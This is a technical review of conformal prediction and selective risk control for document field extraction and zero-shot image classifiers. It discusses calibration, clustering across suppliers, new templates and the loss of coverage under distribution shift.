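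To cover whole receipts, a company can treat each receipt as one data point. It gives each calibration receipt the highest score among its true labels, sorts the 100 receipts from lowest to highest score and, at α = 0.10, uses the 91st score as the threshold. If the receipts are exchangeable, the prediction sets for a new receipt then contain all its true labels with probability at least 90 percent. This guarantee holds even if the words within a receipt are correlated, but the threshold has to be much higher. If misses were independent, it would correspond to about 99.7 percent coverage per token. At the slightly lower level of 99.5 percent (α = 0.005), Rombach and Mehdiyev's prediction sets averaged 12 of the 23 labels, and none contained just one label.

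Rombach and Mehdiyev also used the 100 calibration receipts to choose a version of the model. They had the model label the receipts after each of 75 rounds of training and kept the version with the best result. This breaks the rule that the score function must be fixed before calibration, so the guarantee no longer holds. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) gives a method for restoring coverage after choosing among several split conformal predictors, but for a given input the choice must not depend on the calibration data.

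The selection probably lowered coverage only slightly. For a version fixed beforehand, coverage would vary by about 0.3 percentage points between calibration sets of this size. Even always picking the version with the lowest coverage of the 75 would lower coverage by less than one point on average. The measured 98.3 percent gives no sign of a loss, though LayoutLMv2 also had the best average accuracy per label on those same test receipts. Setting aside another hundred receipts to choose the version would have preserved the guarantee.

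Rombach and Mehdiyev say that exchangeability holds in their study because of the data set, WildReceipt. Whether it does depends on how the data set's creators divided it. *Spatial Dual-Modality Graph Reasoning for Key Information Extraction* (2021) describes WildReceipt as built to test extraction on unseen templates, and the calibration receipts came from the training portion. If the test receipts have templates that the training portion lacks, a calibration receipt is more likely than a test receipt to resemble the receipts the model was trained on.

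### Accepting fields from 800 receipts

The preprint *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) studies rules for accepting extracted values or sending them for review. It uses 13,859 values that Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from 800 receipts in the public CORD collection. The model received each receipt's recognised text, not its image. Only 49.0 percent of the values were correct, so even a rule with a perfect confidence score could accept no more than 54 percent of all values while keeping the share of errors among accepted values (the selective risk) at 10 percent.

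Gurram divided the receipts at random into a calibration half and a test half, keeping all the fields of a receipt together, and repeated this 40 times. The simplest rule he tried accepts values above the least strict cut-off for which

(1 + number of accepted errors) / (1 + number of accepted values) ≤ α

on the calibration half. He says that this controls selective risk on average if the fields are exchangeable. He then describes three ways in which it goes wrong, most of them measured on an earlier set of 6,901 CORD fields at α = 0.10.

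The first is clustering. The design effect was 2.15 on the receipts, 1.84 on a set of English forms and 2.04 on a set of German forms, and reached 2.45 at other cut-offs. With about 17 fields per receipt, 2.15 corresponds to ρ = 0.07. Selective risk averaged 0.105 and was above 0.10 in half of the splits. That proportion is normal for a rule that controls only the average risk and uses nearly all the permitted risk. As Gurram notes, clustering mainly makes results vary more between splits, so the bad splits are worse.

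Fitting the confidence score on the calibration fields did more damage. Gurram trained a model made of many small decision trees to combine several signals, including the language model's stated confidence and its consistency over three attempts, into one score. When he used the same fields to train this model and to set the cut-off, the acceptance rate was 0.416, but selective risk was 0.127 and exceeded 0.10 in 95 percent of the splits, because the score fitted those fields better than new ones. When he trained the score on half of the calibration receipts and set the cut-off on the rest, the acceptance rate fell to 0.266 and risk to 0.092. A logistic regression with five signals, a much less flexible model, had a risk of only 0.105 even when the same fields were used for both steps. A user who tests this reuse with a simple score may therefore not notice the problem until they switch to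 a more flexible one.

The third problem is tied scores. In the first version of the set of 13,859 fields, a software fault set one signal to zero for every field. That signal checks whether the text on the receipt supports the value. The combined score then had only 257 distinct values, against 1,702 on the smaller intact set. A cut-off must accept or reject all fields with the same score together, and the strictest one available accepted 245 values, 11.4 percent of them wrong. No cut-off could pass a test for 10 percent risk. Gurram confirmed the cause by setting the same signal to zero on the intact set, where the acceptance rate under a guarantee that holds with high probability fell from 0.030 to 0.001. The guarantee remains valid with ties like these, but it is useless because almost every field goes to review.

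### What stricter guarantees cost

After repairing the data, Gurram compared rules with increasingly strict guarantees on all 13,859 fields. Each rule has a target risk of at most 0.10, and the last three are Learn-then-Test procedures with δ = 0.10.

| What the rule controls | Independent unit | Acceptance rate | Selective risk | Splits above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk, flexible score | Field | 0.318 | 0.096 | 47.5% |
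| Average risk, simple score | Field | 0.212 | 0.095 | 35% |
| Risk, with 90% probability | Field | 0.171 | 0.068 | 2.5% |
| The same, number of fields divided by the design effect | Field, corrected | 0.140 | 0.051 | 0% |
| Average error rate per document, with 90% probability | Document | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0% |

Both rules control the average, so the drop from 0.318 to 0.212 does not come from a stricter guarantee. The rules use different scores, and all but the first also set separate cut-offs for groups of values according to how well each value matches a place in the text. The next three rows use the same simple score and can be compared more directly. Moving from control on average to control with 90 percent probability lowers the acceptance rate from 0.212 to 0.171, and allowing for the design effect lowers it to 0.140. Gurram considers 0.140 the defensible figure at the level of fields,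 though it is still approximate because he estimated the design effect from the data.

Only the last rule makes no assumption about how the fields within a document depend on one another. It does assume that the documents are independent. It accepted nothing in 19 of the 40 splits. In the others it accepted about 11 percent of the values, at a risk of 0.038. It used the calibration receipts both to fit the simple score and to set the cut-offs. When Gurram used separate receipts for each step, the acceptance rate dropped to 0.6 percent, mainly because fewer receipts remained for the cut-offs.

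The reason is the small number of documents. The rule relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 without using their variance. With 400 calibration receipts and δ = 0.10, the observed average has to be at least √(ln 10 / 800), or 0.054, below the limit. So a single cut-off can pass only if the average error rate per receipt is 4.6 percent or less, assuming that every receipt has at least one accepted value. Testing several cut-offs makes the requirement stricter. A bound that used the variance might need fewer receipts. Gurram names better procedures at the document level as the main open problem.

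The document rule also bounds the average error rate per document, which can differ from the share of all accepted values that are wrong. Suppose nine receipts have one accepted value each, all correct, and a tenth has 50, 10 of them wrong. The average error rate per receipt is 2 percent, but 17 percent of all accepted values are wrong. A company that pays for each wrong value cares about the second number, which the guarantee does not cover.

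The percentages in the last column do not show how often the rule would fail on receipts from elsewhere, because all 40 splits reuse the same 800 receipts. The measured risk in each split is also uncertain by about one percentage point, because a test half has only about 2,200 accepted values under the first rule and these values are correlated.

Gurram froze a version of the first rule and ran it on CORD values from two other language models, recalibrating the cut-off for each. Average risk was 0.093 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.099 for Qwen2.5-14B, both below 0.10, with acceptance rates of 0.167 and 0.149. Three people also checked 149 values that the rule had accepted from the original model and found two wrong, or 1.3 percent. The automatic comparison that labelled the calibration data had counted some correct values as errors, which made the cut-offs stricter than necessary. The rule controls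 errors only as the labels record them, so it would have accepted too many wrong values if the comparison had missed real errors instead.

### New documents from known and new suppliers

Documents can also be correlated with one another, especially invoices from one supplier that share a template. In *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) study data grouped this way, such as repeated measurements on patients, and distinguish between a new observation from a known group and one from a new group.

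For a known supplier, a company can calibrate on that supplier's labelled documents alone if they are exchangeable with the supplier's next document. At α = 0.10, it needs at least nine of them before the prediction sets can exclude any answer. Data from other suppliers may still improve the score. When predicting a number, Dunn and colleagues pull the group's average towards the average of all groups but set the threshold from the group's own data. If the company only needs coverage on average across its current suppliers, and their shares of the incoming invoices stay the same, it can pool their documents and treat each document as one data point.

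Predicting fields from a new supplier requires a different assumption, hierarchical exchangeability. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) defines data as hierarchically exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when whole groups swap places and when observations swap places within a group. Schools and their pupils are an example, if neither the order of the schools nor the order of the pupils in each school matters. Suppliers meet the first condition if the new one is like a random draw from the population that the calibration suppliers came from. Shuffling the fields within each supplier satisfies the second, provided that the field to be predicted is also a random one from its supplier.

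Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, works as follows with K calibration suppliers.

1. Compute the scores of the true answers for all calibration fields, using a model trained on other suppliers.
2. Give each supplier a total share of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its fields, so that a supplier with 5,000 fields counts as much as one with 50.
3. Place the remaining share of 1/(K + 1) at infinity, for the new supplier.
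4. Take as the threshold the smallest score at which the accumulated share reaches 1 − α.

To see why this works, suppose the new supplier's scores were known and replaced the share at infinity. Under hierarchical exchangeability, the new supplier is equally likely to be any of the K + 1, and the new field is equally likely to be any field of its supplier. The new score is then a random draw from the weighted list, so it exceeds the list's 1 − α quantile with probability at most α. Moving the unknown scores to infinity cannot lower the threshold, so this bound still holds. Lee and colleagues also show that, without ties, coverage is at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1).

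The number of suppliers therefore takes the place of the number of calibration examples. With K suppliers, the threshold is infinite if 1/(K + 1) is greater than α, so the method needs at least nine suppliers at α = 0.10 and 49 at α = 0.02. Even a hundred thousand labelled invoices are not enough for a useful set at 90 percent coverage if they come from only eight suppliers. With 19 suppliers at α = 0.10, the threshold is the 94.7 percent quantile of the known weighted scores instead of the 90 percent quantile, which makes the sets larger.

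Leaving out the share at infinity makes the prediction sets smaller, but guaranteed coverage then falls by (1 − α)/(K + 1). With 19 suppliers and α = 0.10, it falls from 90 percent to 85.5. One can also draw one field at random from each supplier and run ordinary split conformal prediction on those fields. This restores exchangeability, but the result depends on the draw. In a simulation by Dunn and colleagues with 100 groups of 100 observations, the lower end of a 90 percent interval ranged from −3.7 to −1.2, depending on which observations they drew from the same data. Averaging over many draws makes the result more stable, and Lee and colleagues prove that this keeps coverage at 1 − α or more.

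They compared the three options in a simulation with a coverage target of 0.80:

| Method | Coverage, 10 groups | Interval width | Coverage, 50 groups | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal prediction | 0.855 | 5.42 | 0.813 | 3.84 |
| Without the share at infinity | 0.766 | 4.36 | 0.795 | 3.69 |
| One observation per group | 0.818 | 4.82 | 0.805 | 3.85 |

Some of the narrowing comes from a better model, since the larger simulation also had more training data, but the differences between the methods shrink as the number of calibration groups grows.

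Coverage also varies more between calibration sets when the documents come from few suppliers. Suppose a company has 10,000 labelled invoices, scores one field on each, and finds that scores from the same supplier have a correlation of 0.3. If the invoices come from 1,000 suppliers with 10 each, the design effect is 3.7, so they are equivalent to about 2,700 independent invoices. If they come from 20 suppliers with 500 each, the design effect is about 151, and they are equivalent to only about 66. For a threshold set at 90 percent coverage, the standard deviation of coverage is then nearly four percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the 1,000 suppliers. Even these figures are too optimistic if several suppliers use the same billing software, because their invoices then share a template and there are fewer independent groups than suppliers.

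A company often has a few labelled documents from a new supplier, but fewer than the nine it needs to calibrate on them alone. Adding them to the other suppliers' calibration data does not work, because those suppliers have complete histories and the new one has only its first few documents. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by treating the new supplier as if it would eventually send as many documents as an established one.

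They choose that established supplier at random from those with more documents than the new one has so far, and remove it from the calibration data. They then use half of the new supplier's labelled documents to adapt the predictions to it, and add the other half to the calibration data. They count each document it has not yet sent as an infinite score. Coverage is again at least 1 − α if the number of documents from a supplier is unrelated to how its scores are distributed. This assumption is questionable for invoices, because the extractor has probably seen more training examples from the suppliers that send the most.

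All of these guarantees for new suppliers are marginal, so 90 percent coverage can mean that the prediction sets miss the correct value every time for one new supplier in ten, with no misses for the rest.

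## New layouts, templates and scan conditions in document extraction

A new layout lowers coverage if it raises the nonconformity scores of the true values. Suppose the calibration invoices have the word "Total" immediately to the left of the amount, while a new supplier puts it at the head of a column, ten lines above. This covariate shift leads the extractor to give the true amount a lower probability than it would on a familiar page. If the lost probability spreads over many other numbers, no value gets high confidence and a review rule sends the field to a person. If it all goes to a subtotal beside the word "Total", the extractor returns the wrong amount with high confidence.

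Layouts and scanners also affect text recognition. On a page with two columns, the software may read straight across and join the billing address to the delivery address. A language model can be just as confident in misread text, so in *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) tested whether scan quality helps to predict errors. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o extract invoice fields and trained classifiers to predict which values were correct. He measured them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random correct value above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.896 with text recognition features alone and 0.880 with features of the language model's probabilities alone. That difference is too small to mean much on 267 test fields, but combining these and other features raised the AUC to 0.928, so scan quality adds information that the model's probabilities lack.

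A worse scanner can cause either covariate shift or concept shift, depending on what counts as the input. If the input is the page image, the shift is covariate, because poor images become more common but the correct answer for each image stays the same. If the extractor receives only the recognised text, as in Gurram's study of receipts, there is concept shift, because the relation between the text and the correct answer changes. For example, a total recognised as "1,280.00" might have been right 99 times in 100 with the old scanner and 95 times in 100 with the new one. The weighting method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) relies on this relation staying the same, so weights computed from the recognised text would not correct for the extra misreadings.

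A redesigned invoice can also put a different field in a familiar position. For example, the box at the bottom right may change from showing the total to showing the amount still due after a deposit. If the box has a new label, the correct answer can still be determined from the page, so this is covariate shift, even though an extractor that relies mainly on position will return the wrong amount with high confidence. If the supplier keeps the label "Total" but starts leaving tax out of the amount, this is concept shift, as it is when a finance team redefines the field.

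### A confidence score based on similar past pages

One way to handle layouts is to check whether a value appears where its field usually does. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Singaporean bank OCBC, describes a system that does this by looking up similar past pages.

1. A vision-language model reads the page image and returns a value and a stated confidence for each field. Text-recognition software separately lists the words on the page with their positions, and the system looks for the value among them.
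2. The system lays a grid of 32 by 32 cells over the page and marks every cell that contains text. These 1,024 zeros and ones, scaled to a vector of length one, describe the layout without its content.
3. It retrieves the 50 past pages whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to this one.
4. It computes the value's offset from the nearest label-like word, z = (centre of value − centre of label) / height of label, which does not depend on page size or resolution. A prior for each field type describes how z varies over all past documents, and the retrieved pages pull this distribution towards their own offsets in proportion to their similarity. The layout score is the logarithm of the probability density at z, averaged over all places where the value occurs on the page before taking the logarithm.
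5. A model made of many small decision trees combines 34 features into one probability that the value is correct. Eleven features concern legibility and 15 the layout. The other eight are checks, such as whether net plus tax equals gross and whether a second vision-language model returns the same value.
6. The system accepts the value if this probability is at least λ, which it chooses by Learn-then-Test on held-out calibration data.

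If the two models return different values, the system keeps the one with the higher probability. In one example, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite mistook the print date in the footer of a broadcast order for the issue date, with a stated confidence of 0.995. Issue dates rarely appear in footers, and the combined probability was only 0.083. The other model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, found the right date, which scored 0.943.

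Jin and colleagues tested the system on DocILE (real invoices), FATURA (synthetic invoices) and VRDU (order forms for political advertising). The table shows acceptance rates at an error target of 10 percent. In cells with two numbers, the first is for Qwen and the second is for Gemini.

| Data set | Values correct | Accepted, model's stated confidence | Accepted, combined score | Accepted, combined score and choice between models |
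|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocILE | 51.7% / 53.8% | 1.6% / 0.1% | 39.3% / 42.6% | 49.4% |
| FATURA | 60.2% / 63.9% | 0.1% / 7.0% | 66.3% / 70.5% | 72.3% |
| VRDU | 63.3% / 63.7% | 2.9% / 0.1% | 60.5% / 66.9% | 70.8% |

The full system accepts 49 to 72 percent of values, while relying on the models' stated confidence accepts only 0.1 to 7.0 percent. Asking a model five times and measuring how often its answers agree did no better, because a model that misinterprets a field tends to give the same wrong answer every time.

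Some of these acceptance rates are close to the highest possible. On FATURA, 60.2 percent of Qwen's values were correct, so a rule that accepts 66.3 percent of them must accept some wrong ones and has a selective risk of at least 9.2 percent. Learn-then-Test usually leaves a wider margin below the target. If half of the 1,850 values were used for calibration, the rule would accept 613 of that half, and at δ = 0.10 it would pass only with 51 errors or fewer (8.3 percent). Jin and colleagues state that the error among accepted values stayed within the target, but they report neither the measured error rates nor δ. The table may therefore show how well the score could perform with an ideal cut-off rather than what the procedure certifies.

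### Unfamiliar templates and the review queue

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the layout features are weakest on a new template. Without similar past pages, the prior falls back on the average over all documents and adds little. They argue that this is a mild limitation for a bank because new templates are rare, the gate sends such values to review instead of wrongly approving them, and a template becomes familiar once a few of its documents are in the index.

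The gate does not ensure that these values go to review. It compares one probability with λ, and the other features, such as sharp print or recognised text that matches the model's answer, can keep that probability high on a page unlike any in the index. Both models may also mistake the amount due for the total, and their agreement then raises the score of a wrong value. The evidence for the claim is indirect. The effective number of retrieved pages that contribute to a field's position prior had the widest effect on the score of any feature, and low numbers reduced the score.

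The retrieval step also does not signal clearly that a page is new. It always returns 50 pages, and if text fills 40 percent of the cells on two unrelated pages at random, their expected similarity is already about 0.4. One of the system's measures of familiarity is

k = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the similarity of the i-th retrieved page. If all 50 similarities are 0.9, k is 50, and if they are all 0.3, k is also 50. It measures how evenly the similarities are spread and not how high they are. The system also uses the highest similarity as a feature, which should be lower on a new template, but the decision trees have to learn how much to lower the probability in response. They can do so only if their training data contain enough unfamiliar pages.

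Jin and colleagues had the data to test the claim directly. For DocILE they used the official validation set of 500 documents. A quarter of these come from layouts absent from the training set, a quarter from layouts with at most three training documents, and half from more common layouts (Šimsa, Šulc and colleagues, 2023, *DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction*). Jin and colleagues sorted the documents by template familiarity but did not break down any of their results that way. They also write that familiarity determines which calibration regime applies. This suggests separate cut-offs for familiar and unfamiliar pages, but the gate they describe has only one cut-off, λ.

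How rare new templates are depends on the business. Šimsa and colleagues also collected 932,000 unlabelled documents, in which some layouts occur up to 100,000 times, so a few templates can dominate. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) note in *VRDU* that companies routinely take on new vendors every year. Rarity also makes errors on new templates harder to notice. Suppose a rule accepts 900 values from familiar templates, of which 54 are wrong, and 100 from new templates, of which 46 are wrong. Selective risk is exactly the promised 10 percent, but almost half of the accepted values from new templates are wrong.

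The same thing happens with prediction sets. Suppose 80 percent of a company's pages have familiar templates and coverage of 0.95, and the other 20 percent have new templates and coverage of 0.60. Marginal coverage is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88,

which looks nearly valid for a target of 0.90. In a test on 500 independent pages, the standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points, so this result would not even be clear evidence of a shortfall. Yet two thirds of all misses occur on the new templates. If the share of new templates rises to 40 percent, coverage falls to 0.81 without any change in either group.

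Testing the new templates separately takes few labels. On 20 new pages from 20 different suppliers, with one value checked per page, a coverage of 0.60 would give eight misses on average, and 0.90 would give two. If coverage were 0.90, eight or more misses would occur only about four times in 10,000 such tests.

Recalibrating on the same mixture of pages restores the marginal guarantee but improves coverage on the new templates only slightly. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, the threshold that raises marginal coverage to 0.90 yields coverage of 0.96 on familiar pages and 0.65 on new ones. The new templates need a separate threshold to reach 0.90.

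### Splits that hold out templates

Most studies of conformal methods for document extraction randomly split one collection into calibration and test sets. If they put each document entirely in one set, the random split makes the calibration and test documents exchangeable, so coverage close to the target does not show what coverage would be on a template that appears in neither set.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that random page splits can overestimate how well a system generalises if pages from the same statement or template are in both the training and test sets. It recommends holding out later periods, whole institutions and whole templates, and reporting results for known and unseen templates separately. If the developer adapts the system with samples from the test institution, those samples no longer count as untouched test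 data.

A study of conformal prediction would assign each template entirely to training, calibration or testing. It could then compute one threshold from held-out documents that use the training templates and another from the calibration templates. Coverage on the test templates with the first threshold would show how much coverage a company loses by calibrating on its current suppliers and deploying on new ones. The second threshold should bring coverage closer to the target, because the calibration templates, like the test templates, are new to the extractor. If the calibration and test templates are random draws from one population, weighting the templates equally, as in hierarchical conformal prediction, gives a coverage guarantee.

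DocILE is well suited to testing on new layouts. Its 6,680 labelled documents are grouped into 1,152 layout clusters, and each document is marked with its cluster number. The labels of the 1,000 test documents are not public, but a researcher can regroup the other 5,680 by cluster. Šimsa and colleagues formed the clusters from the positions of fields that an extraction model had detected, then corrected them by hand. According to *DocILE 2023 Teaser* (2023), a vertical shift, such as one caused by a longer table, does not count as a difference in layout. A held-out cluster therefore has a new arrangement of fields, but not necessarily a new scanner. The labelled documents are all in English and come from two archives, one of files from American broadcasters and one of documents from industries such as tobacco. Holding out one archive would change layout, content and scan quality together.

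The VRDU benchmark tests extraction on both familiar and new templates. Its first task uses a single template, its second draws training and test documents from the same set of templates, and its third uses different templates for training and testing. The benchmark contains 641 advertising forms and 1,915 registration forms for foreign agents, but the registration forms have only three templates, too few to estimate how coverage varies between templates. Jin and colleagues kept the 417 documents in their VRDU index separate from the 200 they evaluated, but they do not mention separating templates, so their test is closer to the second task than to the third.

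A small number of templates limits what a held-out test can show. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising the structure of forms and tables, has 70 templates with 100 documents each, split into 49 templates for training, 10 for validation and 11 for testing. If an extractor fails completely on one test template, the average over all 1,100 test documents drops by nine percentage points. The test templates have four to six regions each, while the training templates have one to eight, so the test leaves out the simplest and most complex forms. If the 10 validation templates were used as calibration groups with a coverage target of 0.90, hierarchical conformal prediction would have to set its threshold at the 99th percentile of the weighted calibration scores.

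### What studies have measured on unfamiliar documents

No published work appears to measure coverage, or selective risk at a calibrated cut-off, on held-out templates, scanners or languages in document extraction. The closest is Gurram's, which also tested his rules on 42 German forms. A cut-off on a simple score accepted 43 percent of values on average (with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points across splits), and the selective risk was 8.7 percent. But he calibrated the cut-off on other German forms from the same collection, so the result does not show how a cut-off calibrated on English documents would perform on German ones. The data and correctness labels for these experiments come from his companion benchmark, VerifyDocBench.

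Kumar tested how well a confidence score transfers by training a classifier on DocILE invoices and applying it, without retraining, to 828 values from the CORD receipts. Its AUC fell from 0.928 to 0.858, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 0.199 to 0.237. After he rescaled the confidences with labelled receipts, the calibration error fell to 0.025. Kumar suggests that about 165 labelled values are enough for this rescaling, but he used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fit normally uses four fifths of the data, or about 660 values.

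These results do not measure coverage, and a lower calibration error does not mean a lower selective risk. Before the rescaling, a cut-off of 0.5 accepted about 81 percent of the receipt values, and 4.6 percent of those were wrong. Afterwards, it accepted about 97 percent, and 10.1 percent of those were wrong. The original confidences were presumably too low on receipts, which made 0.5 a strict cut-off. A conformal rule calibrated on receipts would not need the rescaling, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A company that applies its invoice cut-off to receipts needs to know the error rate among the receipt values it accepts, which Kumar did not test.

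His main accuracy figure for the invoices also needs correcting. He reports 99.1 percent accuracy when the system accepts 80 percent of values, but only about 73 percent of all values were correct, so accuracy at that acceptance rate could not exceed 92 percent. The 99.1 percent must apply to a smaller group of values with the highest confidence.

In *HYCEDIS*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2021) found a much larger drop between companies for a neural network trained to predict whether an extracted value was correct. One part of the network is called a "Multi-modal Conformal Predictor", but it computes no conformal threshold and offers no coverage guarantee. The AUC was 0.90 and the calibration error 0.07 on Japanese invoices from the collection used for training, compared with 0.62 and 0.30 on 68 invoices from another company. With an AUC that low, a confidence cut-off removes few of the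 errors, and selective risk stays near the overall error rate. The network's detector for unusual pages raised the AUC on the new invoices only from 0.60 to 0.62. Extractors were weaker in 2021, so these numbers don't predict how a current system would do, but they show that adding a measure of unfamiliarity to a confidence score is not enough to make the score reliable on unfamiliar pages.

*Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding when to release transcribed text. A vision-language model reads five slightly shifted, cropped or rescaled versions of an image, and the rule accepts the most frequent transcription if the five agree closely enough. On 3,000 images of single words, the rule accepted 89.5 percent of the transcriptions of a small model, LLaVA-Phi3. The share of outputs with at least two character errors for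 every character in the true text fell from 3.37 percent to 0.03 percent. But only 76.7 percent of the accepted transcriptions were exactly right, which is far too low for account numbers. Gong, Lu and colleagues set the cut-offs by hand, and the rule has no conformal guarantee. They tested it on words and short phrases in photographs, not on documents.

Direct comparisons of known and unseen templates measure only accuracy. *VRDU* reports that LayoutLM, its two successors and the extraction model FormNet all did worse on new templates than on familiar ones. *Lightweight Spatial Modeling for Combinatorial Information Extraction From Documents* (2024) also found that every model it tested on MIDV2020, a collection of identity documents, had a lower F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong fields, when the test documents came from countries absent from the training data.

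The same loss of accuracy can change coverage and selective risk by different amounts, depending on how the extractor's confidence changes. Suppose a rule accepts 80 of 100 values on familiar pages and four of them are wrong, a selective risk of 5 percent. On new pages, the extractor gets 20 more of those 80 values wrong. If its confidence in all 20 falls below the cut-off, the rule accepts 60 values with four errors, and selective risk is 6.7 percent. If its confidence stays the same, the rule still accepts 80 values, but with 24 errors, and selective risk is 30 percent.

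## Changes of image style in zero-shot vision-language classifiers

For image classifiers, unlike document extractors, researchers have measured lost coverage directly. Most of these measurements use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. A researcher computes a threshold from half of its 50,000 validation photographs and confirms on the other half that coverage is close to the target. The same threshold then goes to work on images of the same classes that differ from those photographs in a known way. Five collections supply such images:

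- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs, which its makers gathered by following the original procedure as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 sketches of each class.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions, such as drawings and cartoons, of 200 of the classes.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes, all of them images that an older network, ResNet-50, misclassified.
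- ImageNet-C consists of the validation photographs with added noise, blur or other damage, at five levels of severity.

These are mainly covariate shifts.

### Conventional classifiers

Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, ran this experiment on networks trained on ImageNet's labels. The target coverage was 0.90, and coverage fell on nearly every shifted dataset. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 and ViT-B, a larger and newer network, with the average number of classes per prediction set in brackets.

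| Network | Test images | Accuracy | LAC coverage | APS coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | 76.1% | 0.899 (2.1) | 0.899 (9.1) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 0.504 (3.4) | 0.710 (26.6) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-A | 0.03% | 0.029 (3.1) | 0.203 (16.1) |
| ViT-B | Photographs | 84.6% | 0.900 (1.2) | 0.900 (4.6) |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-R | 56.8% | 0.581 (0.95) | 0.836 (27.5) |
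| ViT-B | ImageNet-A | 43.1% | 0.486 (1.2) | 0.803 (16.4) |

ResNet-50 does badly on ImageNet-A because the dataset contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassifies. The other rows show that LAC and APS respond differently when a model becomes unsure. If a model assigns 2 percent probability to each of 50 classes, the LAC set may be empty because no class passes the threshold, while the APS set contains most of the 50. On ImageNet-R, ViT-B's APS sets grew sixfold, while its LAC sets shrank to an average of 0.95 classes, so at least one LAC set in twenty was empty.

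APS coverage fell to between 0.86 and 0.88 for five of the six networks even on ImageNet-V2, which was meant to resemble the original ImageNet. The sixth, DeiT-S, stayed at 0.90, with sets averaging 133 classes. Under reduced contrast, ResNet-50's LAC coverage fell from 0.81 at the mildest level to 0.07 at the harshest. Kasa and Taylor also trained a network to produce small prediction sets. With a target of 0.99, its coverage on ImageNet-V2 was 0.97, the same as for a network with ordinary training.

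### Zero-shot classifiers

A zero-shot classifier might be less sensitive to image style because it has not been fitted to ImageNet's labels and its pre-training data include drawings as well as photographs. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested this on three models of similar size: CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open reproduction trained on the public LAION-2B collection) and Google's SigLIP. They calibrated on half of the validation photographs at α = 0.10 and averaged over 10 random splits. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, they limited the candidate labels to each collection's 200 classes and calibrated only on photographs of those classes, so set sizes for these two collections are not comparable with the others.

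The table shows APS coverage, again with the average number of classes per set in brackets.

| Test images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.90 (11.5) | 0.90 (5.5) | 0.90 (5.0) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.888 (15.8) | 0.871 (7.4) | 0.877 (7.2) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.861 (26.7) | 0.860 (14.1) | 0.864 (9.3) |
| ImageNet-R | 0.901 (5.9) | 0.875 (2.7) | 0.905 (2.7) |
| ImageNet-A | 0.817 | 0.649 | 0.739 |

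Coverage with APS fell by about four percentage points on sketches and hardly at all on renditions, except with OpenCLIP. It fell by 8 to 25 points on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A. LAC did worse, with coverage of 0.77 to 0.84 on sketches and 0.29 to 0.45 on ImageNet-A. Over the three models and four shifted collections, coverage averaged 0.70 for LAC with 2.0 classes per set, 0.82 for RAPS with 4.3, and 0.84 for APS with 9.6. Sharma and Dutta report narrow confidence intervals, but these reflect only the random division of the same images, not how much coverage would vary with sketches by other artists.

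CLIP loses less coverage than the other two models on ImageNet-A, but its sets are larger on the other collections. It spreads its probability more evenly than they do, and its APS sets are two to three times as large as SigLIP's, even when each model is tested only on the images it classifies correctly. The gap remained when Sharma and Dutta gave all three models the same single prompt.

Larger models closed part of the gap on ImageNet-A. From the smallest SigLIP to the largest, accuracy rose from 44 to 80 percent and APS coverage from 0.74 to 0.88. Across nine models, coverage was always lower when the median score of the true class had moved further from its value on photographs. This nearly follows from the definition of coverage, since each model's threshold is fixed and only the scores change. On sketches, accuracy rose from 66 percent for the smallest SigLIP to 73 percent for the largest,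 but coverage stayed between 0.86 and 0.87. The larger model's scores on photographs also improve, which lowers its threshold.

The direction of the change also matters. When Sharma and Dutta calibrated on sketches and tested on ordinary photographs, APS coverage was about 0.93 for all three models. Sketches are harder to classify, so calibrating on them gives a more conservative threshold than photographs need. This makes the prediction sets unnecessarily large, and the user has to know beforehand which collection is harder.

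### How robust APS is

Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) view APS more favourably in *Are Foundation Models for Computer Vision Good Conformal Predictors?*. They tested LAC, APS and RAPS on a range of large pre-trained vision models and concluded that APS does not violate its marginal coverage guarantee in several challenging but realistic scenarios. However, the guarantee does not apply when the calibration and test images come from different distributions, so coverage near the target in those cases is an empirical result for the models and images tested.

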